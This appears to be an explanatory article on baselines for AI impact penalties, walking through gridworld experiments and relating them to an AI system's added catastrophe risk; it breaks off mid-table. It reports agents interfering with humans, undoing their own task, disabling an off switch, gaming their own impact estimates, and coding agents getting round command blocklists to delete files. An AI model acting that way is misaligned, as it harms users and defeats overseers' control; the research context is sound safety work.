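# Baselines in AI impact measures and what they teach about measuring an AI system's added catastrophe risk

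## Impact penalties, baselines and added risk

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent has changed its environment. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's reward, so that the agent scores best when it finishes its task and changes little else. Every impact measure needs a baseline, a real or hypothetical situation to compare with the actual one. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers studied the main options, mostly in toy worlds smaller than a chess board, and found that each common baseline can give the agent an incentive its designer never intended. Estimating how much risk an AI system adds to the world also requires choosing a baseline, so these experiments are relevant there too.

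### What a designer cannot list

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from two examples. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking some eggs. Both agents do something irreversible by default, but the first can avoid it by taking a slightly longer path, while the second can avoid it only by giving up on the task. A designer wants an agent that walks around the vase and still breaks the eggs.

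Taking away reward for breaking vases works for vases, but a cleaning robot might also short an electrical socket or damage a wall. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that it may not be feasible to foresee and penalise every such accident. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to all the others, so an agent that optimises it will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain. In an everyday example from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise that.

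In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain the difficulty by dividing the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is comparatively easy to write because the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part is harder because it has to cover everything else that could happen.

Explicit lists are also brittle, as Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) pointed out about hand-written safety constraints in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Software agents have since provided good examples. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Many of the programs that run such agents have lists of forbidden commands. A list that blocks rm, the standard delete command, still allows unlink, Python's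 os.remove and many other ways to destroy the same file, and 52 of the reports involve filters that check a command's wording but miss its effect. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the loss, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. Public complaints are a poor guide to how often agents misuse file access, but they do show how a list fails.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a general instruction to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and gives deleting files and sending emails as examples. An impact measure is an attempt to express much the same instruction mathematically. It assumes that side effects are bad on average because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want, an assumption Amodei and colleagues make explicit. Where the present state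 does not reflect what people want, a penalty on change protects it as strongly as it would protect a good one.

### Reward minus penalty

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the world at one time step. At each step the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. The agent also receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 50 ten steps away is worth about 45 now. The no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step, is especially important here. It has the same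 effect as switching the agent off for that step.

With these terms, the penalised reward at each step is

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d is the deviation measure (the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number) and β is a weight that the designer picks. Much of what Krakovna and colleagues contributed lies in this separation. A designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure independently, so an experimenter can vary one of them, hold the other fixed, and see which bad behaviour comes from which.

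An example with invented numbers shows how the same formula can lead an agent to avoid breaking a vase but still break eggs for an omelette. Suppose walking around the vase loses the agent 1 point of reward, making the omelette earns 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.5, penalized once. With β = 10, the penalty in either case is 5 points. The agent walks around the vase because breaking it would save only 1 point, but it breaks the eggs because the omelette earns 50. With β below 2 the agent breaks the vase, and with β above 100 it doesn't make the omelette.

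The deviation measure gave the same 0.5 to the vase and to the eggs because it doesn't distinguish intended effects from side effects. The two cases differ only in the size of the task reward. This is still more flexible than a hard constraint against ever making the initial state unreachable, which would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it.

Almost any moderate β works in the invented example, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very small. Designers would naturally start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a single step may take them from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a version of this trade-off among present-day language-model agents, which do one another favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate among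 favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Using that penalty required specifying the harm in advance, which an impact measure is supposed to avoid, so the result is relevant to the choice of β but has little to do with baselines.

### What to compare with

Most of the literature uses one of three baselines. The initial-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

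If only the agent changes anything, the initial state and the inaction baseline are the same. They can differ when other people and processes are also changing the world, and the wrong choice can then reward an agent for blocking changes that others bring about (interference) or for undoing the results of its own task (a form of offsetting). In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) interpret each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. For the initial state, this is the arrangement the agent found on arrival. For inaction, it is the processes already running at that time, and for stepwise inaction, it is processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people tend to.

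### How far from the baseline

Write c for the current state and b for the baseline state. The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting from c to b, and to state it one needs a definition of reachability. Let N be the number of steps that a policy takes to get from state x to state y. Then

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᵣ^N

where γᵣ, the reachability discount factor, is greater than 0 and at most 1. A state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With γᵣ = 1 the formula gives undiscounted reachability, which is the highest probability with which an agent could ever get to y, however slowly. With a smaller γᵣ, distance counts too. The unreachability measure is whatever is missing from 1:

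unreachability(c; b) = 1 − R(c; b)

Suppose an agent has moved a chair and would need ten steps to restore the original state. Without discounting, that state is fully reachable, so the agent receives no penalty. With a discount factor of γᵣ = 0.99, the state's reachability is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the penalty is about 0.10. Discounting therefore extends the penalty, which would otherwise cover only irreversible changes, to changes the agent could reverse with some effort.

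The trouble with unreachability shows up in the Box environment, one of the test worlds that Leike and colleagues built. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, and a box stands between it and its goal. It earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step. It can walk straight down, which pushes the box permanently into a corner, or take a detour and push the box to the right, where it can still push it back. A hidden score that the agent never sees deducts 10 points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same environment to test language-model agents, reports that the short route earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, while the detour earns 43 of each. An agent trained on the visible reward alone thus gains 2 points by pushing the box into the corner, and a penalty helps only if it deducts over 2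 points more for the short route than for the detour.

Unreachability gives the designer no such difference to work with. After pushing the box right, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and cannot restore the initial state. Both pushes are irreversible in this strict sense. After either one, the reachability of the baseline is 0 and the deviation is 1, the maximum, so raising β increases the penalty for both equally. Because of the same defect, an agent that has broken one vase gets the same penalty as one that has broken a hundred. With the initial state as the baseline, breaking the other ninety-nine adds no penalty.

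Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at every state and not only at the baseline state:

relative reachability(c; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The penalty is the average loss in reachability over all states s, counting gains as zero, where |S| is the number of states. If a world has four states, and the baseline can reach all four but the current state can reach only three, then without discounting, three terms of the sum are 1 − 1 = 0 and one is 1 − 0 = 1, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/4.

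Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that starts with both vases whole can reach all four states. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the one with both broken, so the penalty is 1/2. (With discounting, the penalty is (1 + γᵣ)/4, or 0.4975 for γᵣ = 0.99.) If it then breaks the second vase, it can reach only its current state, and the penalty rises to 3/4. An unreachability penalty would be 1 after the first vase is broken and would stay at 1 after the second.

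With n vases there are 2^n states, of which 2^(n−k) remain reachable after k vases are broken, so the undiscounted penalty is 1 − 1/2^k. Breaking the first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. The relative reachability penalty therefore grows with the number of broken vases, but each one adds half as much as the one before, because the measure counts states rather than vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The unweighted count is good enough in the Box environment, because pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes fewer states unreachable.

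Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, is about how well an agent could do at various goals, where relative reachability is about which states it could get to. Let G be a set of goals, each with its own reward function, and let V(x; g) be the most reward that an agent could collect from state x onwards if it pursued goal g. In the averaged form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

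attainable utility penalty(c; b) = (1/|G|) · Σ |V(b; g) − V(c; g)|

with the sum running over the goals. Suppose there are two goals, worth 10 and 4 at the baseline and 7 and 6 now. The changes are 3 and 2 in size, so the mean absolute change is 2.5. Turner and colleagues themselves add up the changes and divide by the total value under the no-op. If the no-op leads to the baseline here, that gives 5/14, or about 0.36. The division has a practical purpose, since the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiply both goals' rewards by ten and the mean change becomes 25, while the ratio stays at 0.36.

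The choice of goals matters surprisingly little to how agents behave under this measure. Turner and colleagues drew goals at random, thirty at a time by default, and their agents kept the box out of the corner. Five random goals were enough. They suggest this is because abilities are related. Damaging an expensive machine in a factory, for example, makes many different goals harder to achieve there, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not in the set. The choice of goals can still change the scale of the penalty. With one goal per vase, worth 1 while that vase is whole and 0 afterwards, the penalty for breaking k of n vases is k/n, and the hundredth broken vase adds as much to it as the first.

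Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one goal for each state and a reward of 1 for reaching it. Computing it exactly takes much more computation than attainable utility does, because it requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is infeasible for anything much larger than a gridworld.

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three deviation measures with all three baselines in the Box environment. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and averaged the results over 20 runs. On a scale where 0 is the box in the corner and 1 is the ideal detour, agents with no penalty scored 0. With every baseline, agents with the unreachability penalty also scored 0, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. For each penalty, the researchers tried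 eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on the hidden score, which a designer in the real world would not have. The success of relative reachability and attainable utility therefore shows that a good β exists, but not how to find it. The failure of unreachability is the firmer finding, since it scored 0 even with the best of the eight values.

### Counting losses or counting all change

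The relative reachability formula above counts only decreases, while the attainable utility formula counts absolute change, up or down. Either way of counting can be used with either measure. In the example with two goals, the first fell from 10 to 7 and the second rose from 4 to 6. Counting only decreases gives a mean of 1.5, the average of 3 and 0, while counting absolute change gave 2.5.

Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to argue that an impact penalty should count gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Suppose that an agent's operators are about to switch it off, and that it will stay on only if it disables the off switch. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility on nearly every goal. A penalty on absolute changes counts that increase, while a decrease-only penalty does not. In a small environment built around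 this case, Turner and colleagues found that agents with decrease-only penalties disabled the switch and that agents with their full penalty, given a simulation of delayed effects, did not. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split when they used the inaction baseline.

The drawback of absolute counting is that it discourages improvement. If the two goals had gone from 10 and 4 to 12 and 9, both would have become more attainable, yet the mean absolute change would be 3.5, a larger penalty than for the mixed outcome above. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this problem. No way of counting seems to avoid both problems, because the difference between the off switch and an ordinary improvement has to do with who ought to have control, which the number doesn't measure.

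Lindner and colleagues make a related objection using the example of a chemical plant run by an agent that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, so the toxic reaction receives the smaller penalty. Tuning β does not help, because a high β shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the preference for toxic waste in place. An attainable utility measure could in principle account for toxicity if it used the right goals, but the designer would then have to specify what is good and bad about the environment, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary.

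One response is to measure the harm itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the value of an outcome, by the designer's own preferences, with the value the world would have had with no agent deployed. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so the paper adds a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far an agent lowers the value from the baseline towards this point. In the paper's worked example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the lower point is 0, so an agent that leaves a value of 3.9 has moved the world halfway to the lower point, while one that lowers the value by 0.1 has moved it just over 1% of the way.

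An AI system's added catastrophe probability is also a difference from a baseline. It is the chance of catastrophe by some date with the system, minus the chance under a stated alternative. If a badly chosen baseline can turn a reasonable penalty into a bad incentive, it may also distort this probability, making a dangerous system look harmless or a harmless one look dangerous. The question is which of the known baseline faults carry over to this probability and which apply only to penalties.

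## Comparing with the initial state, and the incentive to interfere

Turner and colleagues call the initial state the obvious candidate for a baseline. A designer can record it once, when the agent starts, and needs no model of what would have happened otherwise. It also matches the rule of leaving a room as you found it.

### Leaving no trace

Robotics researchers applied this rule to safe exploration, which means letting a robot learn by trial and error without breaking itself or its surroundings. Many learning methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that most physical systems lack this property because they would break before a robot could explore much. They defined safety in terms of ergodicity, so a safe explorer remains able to return.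 They tested their method on problems that included exploring Martian terrain.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, one to attempt the task and a reset policy to restore the initial state. Before each step of an attempt, the program estimates how well the reset policy could do afterwards, which in the simplest case is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over at once. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

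The estimate that triggers a reset is in effect a learned version of R(c; b), with the initial state as b. It works well here because, as in the Box environment, the agent causes every difference from the initial state.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason for a designer to preserve the initial state of a room full of objects that nobody thought about. People were acting in the room long before the robot arrived, so its state already reflects what they want. Suppose Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, although many ways of walking around would have broken it, so she probably cares about it. Lindner and colleagues rely on this observation when they describe a penalty on change as a coarse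 approximation of the environment part of the reward.

This is a good argument for keeping the vase whole, but a weaker one for keeping everything where it was, because people also arrange for things to change while they are away or busy. Turner and colleagues mention the hands of a clock. A penalty measured from the initial state would count a deviation as soon as the hands moved.

### The sushi belt

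Krakovna and colleagues built the Sushi environment, a gridworld version of a conveyor belt restaurant, to test how an agent responds to such changes. After each action the agent takes, the belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right, towards a hungry human who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses none for moving. It can get there by going left and then down, which leaves the sushi alone, or by stepping into the sushi's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

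A simplified count shows where the incentive to take the dish comes from. If we ignore the agent's own position, the dish has four possible states: at the start of the belt, further along it, off the belt, or eaten. We also assume that the agent can put a dish it has removed back on the belt, but not at the start. All four states are reachable at the outset. Once the human has eaten, only one is reachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 3/4. If the agent has taken the dish off the belt, three are reachable and the penalty is 1/4. With β = 10, depriving the human of a meal therefore reduces the agent's penalty by 5 points at every later step. Lowering β doesn't help, because the task reward is the same on both routes and the agent will prefer the one with the smaller penalty, however small the difference.

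The inaction baseline removes the incentive to take the dish. If the agent had done nothing, the human would have eaten too, so the baseline state can also reach only one situation. An agent that leaves the dish alone has therefore lost nothing relative to the baseline, and its penalty is 0, which taking the dish cannot lower. The stepwise inaction baseline also works here, because the belt moves whether or not the agent acts.

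In the experiments, agents were scored on a scale where 0 is taking the sushi and 1 is leaving it alone. With the initial-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every deviation measure. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding the initial-state penalty made a mostly harmless agent worse. Even the best of the eight values of β tested did not prevent the interference. Using discounting, or counting all change instead of only losses, also made little difference, which leaves the baseline as the cause.

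Unreachability did well in Sushi with the initial-state baseline only because the belt moves after the agent's first action. The initial state then becomes unreachable no matter what the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, points out that this is equivalent to penalizing each movement, which gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly and no reason to touch the dish. If the dish had instead stood still on a counter until the human ate it, an agent could have kept the initial state reachable by taking the dish away, and unreachability would have rewarded that as well.

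### Stopping the pallet

Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a different environment when they measured impact by attainable utility. A pallet moves left towards a human, and the agent blocks it on contact. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, and a hidden score deducts 2 points if it stops the pallet. Of the agent variants they compared, only the one with the initial-state baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet. This agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, so a lack of foresight does not explain why it blocked the pallet.

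Stopping a moving object is sometimes the right thing to do. If the belt in the restaurant carried a vase towards a drop, taking it off would be a rescue, but a penalty that only measures the loss of reachable states treats the vase and the sushi the same. Replying to a reader's question in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) argues that a baseline should describe what happens by default rather than what ought to happen, because its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong.) If someone dies while the agent is switched off, the death is not part of the agent's impact. A designer who wants the agent to rescue vases or people has to specify that in the task reward.

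Using the initial state as the baseline fails to filter out changes the agent didn't cause, because everything that has happened since the agent started is attributed to it. An estimate of an AI system's added catastrophe probability would have the same flaw if it measured the change in risk since the system's release. If a war broke out after the release, the estimate would include the risk from the war. The estimate would then be wrong, and if an agent were rewarded for keeping it low, as might happen under a cap on total risk, the agent would also have a reason to interfere in the war.

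### The initial state as evidence

Shah and colleagues draw a different lesson from their own observation about Alice. Their method uses the initial state as evidence of what she wants, and does not try to preserve it for its own sake. It describes a state by features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight in Alice's unknown reward. Write θ for the list of weights. The method looks for the θ that makes the observed initial state most probable:

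p(initial state | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

The sum is over every sequence of actions Alice could have taken that ends in the initial state. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the reward it has inferred and the reward it was given.

One of their tests adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for any difference from the initial features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. The robot that inferred Alice's reward left the train running. It gave a negative weight to broken trains and no weight to the train's position, because a preference about position would not have helped explain the initial state. A robot with a relative reachability penalty, measured from a baseline of no-ops, also did not break the train.

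Krakovna and colleagues had expected the inference method to cause interference in changing environments because it starts from the initial state. The toy train example is evidence against that, but it is a fairly easy case because the train moves all the time. A dish that is about to be eaten for the first time might be harder. If Alice had several chances to eat it and left it alone, a robot using the method could infer that she wants it left uneaten, and might then take it away from her guest.

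Inference allows the robot to make changes that people want, which a penalty on change discourages. In another test, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and the task reward covers only the purple door. Both penalties treated using up a battery as a side effect, so the robots with those penalties let the train stop. The inferring robot delivered the next battery because the initial state, with one battery missing and the train running, suggested that people wanted the train kept running.

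The method did worse than the penalties when the vase stood far from any path that Alice would have taken. Her behaviour then gave no evidence about vases, so the robot walked over this one, while both penalties protected it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more possible pasts, including some in which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase again. Shah and colleagues note that the method would not infer that people prefer an atmosphere with oxygen, because people did nothing to put the oxygen there. This limitation could matter more for capable systems. The method also needs hand-written features and a known model of how the world changes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later placed the idea in a general framework that treats the initial state as one of many kinds of human choice a robot can learn from.

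### A definition of interference

Blocking a pallet could be part of an agent's job, so a definition of interference has to separate the task from whatever the designer added to discourage side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, do this by setting the task reward to zero. The agent then receives only the auxiliary reward, which may be a penalty or a bonus. A default policy, such as taking the no-op at every step, describes what the agent does when it has no task. For any policy π, let

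W(π) = the expected value of Σ γ^k · (auxiliary reward at step k)

An interference incentive exists if some policy π has W(π) > W(default policy). In the simplified sushi count with β = 10, the agent earns −7.5 points per step after the meal if it leaves the dish alone and −2.5 if it takes the dish. A penalty measured from the initial state therefore creates an interference incentive.

The 2020 paper applies the definition to its own method, which is based on future tasks. Side effects matter, on this view, because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to do other tasks, each of which consists of reaching some goal state:

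auxiliary reward in state s = β · (1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · γ^N(s; i)

Here F(i) is the weight of future task i, and N(s; i) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal from state s. The bonus has no factor of 1 − γ in the final state of an episode. If the only future task is to return to the initial state, the bonus is the reversibility reward that Eysenbach and colleagues used.

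This basic version has no explicit baseline, but it has much the same effect as a penalty measured from the initial state. The agent does best by keeping as many goals as possible achievable, no matter who or what would otherwise prevent them.

The paper proves that this creates an interference incentive in a world with just two states. In x₀, some food is uneaten, and in x₁, a human has eaten it. (The food is added here for illustration.) Action a lets the human eat, which irreversibly moves the world from x₀ to x₁. Action b prevents the human from eating and keeps the world in x₀. The default policy is to take action a.

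From x₀, the agent is already at goal 0 and one step away from goal 1, so the two goals contribute 1 and γ. From x₁, goal 1 contributes 1 and goal 0 contributes nothing. The auxiliary rewards are

in x₀: β(1 − γ)(F(0) + γF(1))
in x₁: β(1 − γ)F(1)

Both policies start in x₀ and earn the same there. After that, an agent that prevents the meal keeps earning the reward for x₀, while the default policy earns the reward for x₁. Preventing the meal is therefore better exactly when F(0) + γF(1) > F(1), which rearranges to

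F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99 and equal weights of 0.5, the condition holds, since 0.5 > 0.005. For β = 1, preventing the meal earns 0.995 in total and allowing it earns 0.505. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to give the goal with the food eaten at least 100 times the weight of the goal with the food uneaten. Even if that were possible here, the designer would need to know in advance which changes other people were going to make.

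### Filtering future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by giving no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. While the agent works, the method also simulates a reference agent that has followed the default policy from the initial state for the same number of steps. It then imagines both of them attempting the same future task. Whichever reaches the goal first has to wait there, and the reward comes only when the other arrives. If the agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the contribution of the task changes from γ^n to

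γ^max(n, n′)

In the two-state world, the reference agent is in x₁ after one step and can never return to x₀. Goal 0 is then worth 0 to any agent, even one that has kept the food uneaten. Goal 1 is worth 1 to an agent that followed the default policy, and γ to one that kept the food uneaten, because it still needs one more step. The totals are now 0.500 for preventing the meal and 0.505 for allowing it.

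In any deterministic world, an agent following some policy π gets γ^max(n, n′) for a given future task at each step. This is at most γ^n′, because γ is below 1. An agent following the default policy is in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly γ^n′. The default policy therefore does at least as well on every task at every step. The weights on tasks and steps are never negative, so adding up the rewards preserves the inequality, and W(π) ≤ W(default policy) for every π. This proof does not apply when events depend on chance, and the incentive to interfere can then return.

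The paper tested the filter in a version of Sushi where the fastest path avoids the dish, so an agent has to take a detour to interfere. It also used the Box environment and Soko-coin, a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban in which an agent collects coins and may push boxes into places where it can no longer move them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode with exactly calculated auxiliary rewards.

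| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interferences) | Box (side effects) | Soko-coin with two boxes (side effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversibility avoids interference in Sushi only because the initial state is unreachable from the start, as with the unreachability penalty. It fails in Soko-coin for the same reason. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the agent loses the reward for being able to return to the initial state, and pushing boxes against walls doesn't reduce its reward any further. The future task method without the filter prevents those side effects in Soko-coin, but in Sushi the agent takes the detour and removes the sushi in every episode.

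Exact calculation is feasible only in very small worlds, and it ran out of memory on Soko-coin with three boxes. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to estimate how reachable each goal is. With these estimates, agents interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it. The number of side effects in the other environments was the same with and without the filter (0.22 per episode in the Box environment, for example). The proposition assumes exact values, so it does not rule out the remaining interference.

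In a deterministic world, the filtered bonus gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Other researchers have also moved away from the initial state. Lindner and colleagues found in a 2021 review that recent work mainly used the two inaction baselines. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) set the initial state aside because it encourages stagnation, which does not seem desirable in the real world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it can penalise changes that the agent did not cause. Marklund and colleagues describe the usual baseline in this literature as a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

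## Comparing with a world where the agent did nothing, and the incentive to undo its task

With the inaction baseline, the agent had no reason to take the sushi, because the human eats it in the comparison world too.

The idea of comparing with a world that lacks only the agent's own contribution is older than the gridworld experiments. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking about very powerful AI systems with simple goals. A system whose goal is to filter spam could shut down the entire internet, and one whose goal is to make paperclips could take over the Earth's resources to make more of them. They proposed giving such a system the utility function

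U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ has the same role as β. They also put an upper limit on u and make it fairly easy to get close to that limit, so that the system can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on the task.

### A switch that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one where the AI never turned on. To assign probabilities to that second world, they need the AI to have some chance of staying off, so they imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. X is the event that the signal gets through. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, because P(world | not-X) is conditional on the signal having been blocked.

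They would also put the AI in a sealed box, to hide from people whether it is on rather than to contain it. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence.

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, because any action at all rearranges atoms everywhere sooner or later. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. They want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI's own electricity use can't be on the list, but the electricity use of the whole county could be. If v is one combination of values, the penalty is

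R = the maximum, over all v, of |P(v | X) − P(v | not-X)|

Suppose there are only two yes/no variables, and each of their four combinations has probability 0.25 with the AI off. If the AI changes these probabilities to 0.27, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.23, then R is 0.02. If it takes control and makes one combination certain, R is 0.75.

If the list is long, the largest single difference can be tiny even when the AI changes a great deal. With 100 independent yes/no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, every combination has a probability of about 10^−30. If an AI permanently fixed ten of the variables, some combinations would become 1,024 times as likely, but R would still be below 10^−27. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. For example, the sum of the differences over all combinations would register this change.

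One advantage of using probabilities is that unpredictable effects mostly drop out. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that vote. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the probabilities hardly change. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that if only foreseeable effects count, an AI might be free to release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Naiff and Goel also point out that because the probabilities are the AI's own estimates, it has an incentive to alter its model of the world until its impact looks small.

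The same expression gives an AI system's added catastrophe probability if we replace v with the single event of a catastrophe by a fixed date and drop the absolute value signs. The result is P(catastrophe | X) − P(catastrophe | not-X), where the baseline is the case in which the switch fails.

### Exempting the result

This kind of penalty also discourages success. If the AI cures someone's cancer, the world differs from one where it stayed off. Armstrong and Levinstein note that even a report that the AI had done something might affect AI development or economic policy.

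One of their remedies is to compare two worlds in which the task succeeds. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if it fails to turn on. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners make an announcement, A. The penalty now compares P(v | X, A) with P(v | not-X, A), so it compares a world where the AI picked the winning stock with one where the random choice did. The owners are equally rich in both, so their new wealth doesn't count as a deviation and the AI has no reason to take it away.

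In this example P(A | not-X) is 1/1000. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this probability to be too low, because a world in which something wildly improbable has happened may be strange in other ways, and the AI would be free to make the actual world equally strange. The remedy therefore suits picking stocks better than curing cancer, because a random message would almost never lead to a cure. The gridworld experiments that followed had no such exemption, and their agents did have an incentive to undo their own work.

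### A policy of no-ops

In the gridworlds, a policy of constant no-ops replaces the failed switch. An idle agent is not quite the same as an absent one because, as Lindner and colleagues note, its presence alone can influence the environment. Calculating this baseline requires simulating what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and in the experiments the program that calculated the penalty had full knowledge of the environment.

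In a deterministic world, the inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. An agent that takes only no-ops is always in the baseline state, where all the deviation measures described so far are 0. None of these measures can be negative, so no other policy can have a lower penalty. If the task reward is zero, then, no policy beats doing nothing, which is the condition for there being no interference incentive. As with the filtered bonus, the argument fails where events depend on chance.

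It also applies only to an agent without a task. Completing a task usually requires leaving the baseline, and the agent may then gain by returning to it.

### The vase on the belt

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of their paper on side effects, tested this with a variant of the Sushi environment. The belt carries a vase, which falls off and breaks when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and in this version of the experiments that reward is the only difference between the two environments. Every episode lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave it off.

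If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. A whole vase is therefore a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty as long as the vase stays whole. It can end the penalty and still keep the 50 points by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

A simplified count of states gives the size of the incentive. If we ignore the agent's own position, the vase can be on the belt, off the belt or broken. Once it has broken, only one of these three states is reachable, while an agent that has saved the vase can still reach all three. If the penalty is undiscounted relative reachability and counts gains as well as losses, saving the vase produces a deviation of 2/3, because two of the three states are reachable that would not have been. With β = 1.5, the penalty is 1 point per step.

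Suppose the rescue takes two steps, which leaves 18, and the vase would have broken by then. Keeping the vase safe costs 18 points, for a total of 32. If the agent needs five steps to put the vase back and see it fall, it pays about 5 points and then nothing, for a total of 45. Changing β doesn't help:

| β | Penalty per step | Save the vase and keep it | Save it, then put it back | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
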